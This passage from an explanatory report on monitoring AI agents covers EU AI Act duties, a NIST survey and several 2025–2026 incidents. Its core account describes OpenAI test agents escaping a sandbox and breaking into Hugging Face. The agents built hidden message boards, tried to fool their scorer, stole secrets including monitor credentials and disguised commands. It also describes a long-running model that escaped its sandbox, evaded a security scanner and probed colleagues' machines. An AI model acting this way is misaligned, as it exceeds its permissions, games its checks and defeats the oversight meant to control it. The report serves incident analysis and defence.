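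| Duty | Who | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Annex I |
| Build the system to record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | The same dates |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The same dates |
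| Monitor the system in use and report risks to the provider (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days at most (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists post-market monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much these obligations require in practice before December 2027, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan that providers must write.

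The Act exempts high-risk agents launched before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model might count as such a change, depending on how much it alters the design, so an update could end the exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Reports of serious incidents normally go to a national authority. Under the Omnibus, with some exceptions, they go to the EU's AI Office when the same provider develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it.

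None of these articles requires a behavioural baseline or an anomaly score. A provider could meet the logging duty by keeping records that nobody searches for signs of attack, though Article 72 would still require it to analyse how the system performs. The logging duty does set a minimum retention period, which some products don't meet. ChatGPT's compliance logs, for example, are kept for only 30 days.

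The Omnibus mentions agents by name only in passing, in a new annex that lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that define which technologies an assessment body may certify.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

The United States has no comparable federal duty, and NIST's publication on the subject gives no instructions. Rao and colleagues, who worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Behaviour analytics belongs mostly to security, although comparing behaviour with a baseline can also reveal that an invoice agent has stopped working properly.

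They support monitoring because controlled tests can't reproduce real use, and they want its results used to design later tests, as the two-email attack was.

Practitioners said there were no trusted standards for monitoring. They didn't know which commercial tools anyone had assessed, and they were often unsure what to measure. The right measures depend on the use, so one company's monitoring setup may not suit another. One participant said that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results is extremely important but that people ignore it. A vendor ignores it, for example, when it claims that its product stops 80% of attacks without giving a sample size or saying which attacks.

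## What real incidents show about each stage

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how failures can get past pre-deployment checks and how long they can go unnoticed. Three involve OpenAI, which has published long accounts of two, so the list partly reflects which companies publish such accounts. "Not established" in the table again means a point is unconfirmed.

| Incident | What the agent did | Checks beforehand | Who noticed, and when | What changed |
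|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data without a click from the user | Not established | Outside researchers, after release | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Meta, March 2026 | An internal agent exposed data for about two hours | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal | Not established | OpenAI learned of it in August; who noticed first not established | Not established |
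| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test broke into another company | OpenAI had tested the sandbox | Hugging Face first; OpenAI made the link about a week after the attack ended | Monitoring of tests, tighter isolation, new rules for stopping a test |
| Long-running model, 2026 | An internal OpenAI model acted outside its limits | OpenAI's existing evaluations | OpenAI, during limited internal use; delay not established | New tests and training, and a monitor that reviews whole runs |

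### EchoLeak, Meta and the Medicare portal

EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw: an attack could work without the victim opening or clicking anything. Outside researchers tested the product as a red team would before launch, but companies were already using it. Because the researchers were demonstrating a flaw, the case can't show whether behaviour analytics would have detected a real attack.

Two hours is a short exposure compared with the other delays here, but the invoice agent could process about 540 invoices in that time. Entra's offline detections can take up to two days to produce an alert, so the alert could arrive long after such an exposure had ended.

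The OpenAI agent opened the Medicare files on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it six to eleven weeks later. By then, logs kept for only 30 days, such as ChatGPT's compliance logs, would have expired unless someone had copied them elsewhere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to its technical report, OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the research model did most of the damage.

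OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had tested the sandbox but left out the safeguards that protect its customers, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

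ExploitGym had already said that some of its tasks might be impossible. Testers could deliberately include a few impossible tasks to check that an agent stops. For the invoice agent, one might be an invoice with no purchase order in the database.

#### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response |
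| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage, then signs that agents had taken administrator access | Took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

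Detection worked on 27 June. The monitoring tool flagged a real problem, and the responders found the right test and the message board that the agents had built inside Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted to supply them with software packages. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Rebuilding Artifactory happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act" fits better, at least for May and June, because employees had seen both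 the board and the internet access.

Even on 19 July, responders acted more slowly than the agents. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. A company should therefore keep its monitoring credentials out of reach of the agents it monitors.

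The alert also concerned a different attack, in which the agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

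#### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the company's anomaly detection with finding the intrusion. A language model sorts its security signals, and the correlation between several of them revealed the compromise.

A later account is less favourable. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's report of 27 July. According to the report, several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the alerts weren't given a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were connected late.

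The first known leak from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last recorded action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Investigators later recovered roughly 17,600 actions, counting from 9 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face. The agents had carried out 94% of these by the end of Sunday.

All three alerts at OpenAI also came on a Saturday or Sunday. This may be a coincidence, but agents run on weekends too. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

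Stored logs weren't enough for the investigation either. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. A company that plans to investigate its agents with a language model should test the model on realistic attack logs beforehand.

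Hugging Face saw the attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that the company first reported only that an unknown model had powered them. OpenAI, which owned the agents, didn't know they had attacked anyone. Connecting the two investigations required comparing credentials and account names, much as an analyst needs a shared identifier to join records from two clouds.

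#### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI already monitored models' chains of thought in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring for training and evaluation whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

It has also changed what happens after an alert. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test kept running after responders confirmed that the activity was real.

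If staff take the full time allowed in both periods, an agent still has an hour to act. In the July test, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

Other changes restrict what agents under test can reach. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment and began requiring stronger isolation for risky code. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

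### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller failure that the company caught itself. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour.

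In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

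In another case, the model worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the scanner. A monitor that read this text would have had a good chance of detecting the workaround, while one that judged each action separately might have missed it.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

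- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

When the monitor pauses a run, the user decides whether to continue. This makes sense for an interrupted calculation, since the user knows what the job requires. It would be a weak control for payments, because the clerk who started the invoice agent may approve the same mistake twice.

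To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the replay wasn't an exact comparison.

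Some of the misses look more serious than the rating suggests. OpenAI appears to have given more weight to the result than to the attempt. In one, the model connected to other machines for no good reason and tried and failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. A security team would want to know if a person did that. In another, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

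OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The two statements are consistent because the new monitor covered internal use of the long-running model, while the break-in came from evaluations without such monitoring.

### Delays, outsiders and unwatched tests

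In these cases, some of the delay came before the first alert and some after. In the Hugging Face case, 55 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the day OpenAI made the connection. A better detector could have shortened only part of that delay, because employees noticed the access at around the time it began and two later alerts led responders to real problems. A company that measures only the time until its first alert would miss most of this delay, so it should also measure the time until someone stops the agent.

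Outsiders noticed the problem first in at least two of the five cases. Outside researchers found EchoLeak, and Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew about it. A company that deploys agents should therefore make it easy for others to report a problem. For example, an invoice agent's emails to suppliers should name someone to contact about anything strange, and that person should be able to suspend the agent.

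The Hugging Face break-in and the GitHub submission both happened during evaluations. A test can be riskier than production because it may use a new model, remove safeguards and include attacks, yet developers often treat testing as the safe stage and leave monitoring until launch. A company that tests its invoice agent against malicious invoices should record those runs as carefully as real ones and watch for anything leaving the test network.

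### What analytics might have caught

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after it understood the incident. OpenAI also used what it had learned to make its investigation's monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Even if the estimate is right, an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June.

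OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A block would not have depended on a decision by on-call staff, as the response to the 27 June alert did.

Elastic has matched its detection rules to the stages of the attack and says they already watch for these types of behaviour. This shows that the rules are relevant, but not that they would have changed the outcome, since Hugging Face's existing tools also produced signals and the difficulty was in prioritising them.

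The published timeline suggests some simpler measures, although nobody has tested them on this incident. OpenAI gave the agents access to Artifactory so that they could install software. The agents built the first message board with their existing credentials, without exploiting a flaw, which suggests that a permission review could have caught the problem. A fixed rule against writing files to Artifactory could have raised an alert on 20 April, when an agent first wrote one there.

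A baseline might have been less useful. Agents had been leaving messages in Artifactory since May, so a baseline learned from the 30 days before the July attack could have treated some of that activity as normal. Many of the test runs also shared one Artifactory credential until early July, which would have made it hard to learn what any one agent usually did.

Monitoring also depends on a record that the agents can't change. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale cases of an agent making one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but this is unclear from either report. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not human reviewers, but a falsified command could mislead an investigator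 too. Investigators can check the recorded commands against the logs of the system that received them.

### Failures that never become public

Published incidents are a poor sample of all failures, because companies have little reason to announce the failures their monitoring stops. Suppose a company's agents go wrong 100 times in a year, and monitoring stops 98 of these failures before they do any harm. The other two affect customers and reach the news, so readers can't distinguish this company from one that has no monitoring and whose agents went wrong only twice.

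Successful pre-deployment checks also leave no incident to report, such as when a reviewer removes the invoice agent's access to payroll before launch. Five published cases therefore can't show what share of failures either stage catches.

Published incidents can't show the typical detection delay either. Failures that were caught quickly are missing from the sample, which makes the published delays look long. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing, and their delays are still growing.

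OpenAI's report on its long-running model is an exception, because the company caught the failure itself and published it anyway. But OpenAI also had a good outcome to report, since it repaired the model and put it back in use. A company that paused an agent and never found a fix would have less reason to write about it.

Outside investigators can correct some of this bias if they have enough access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June, and OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope, so the only account of who saw which alert, and when, comes from OpenAI.

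METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The investigations would also examine whether a developer's planned fixes address those causes, and a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

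A company can avoid the selection effect in its own records by logging the failures it stops. For the invoice agent, each entry could record whether a review, a test, an inline check, an alert or a supplier's phone call caught the problem, and how long that took. After a year, the company would know more about which of its checks work than it could learn from the news.
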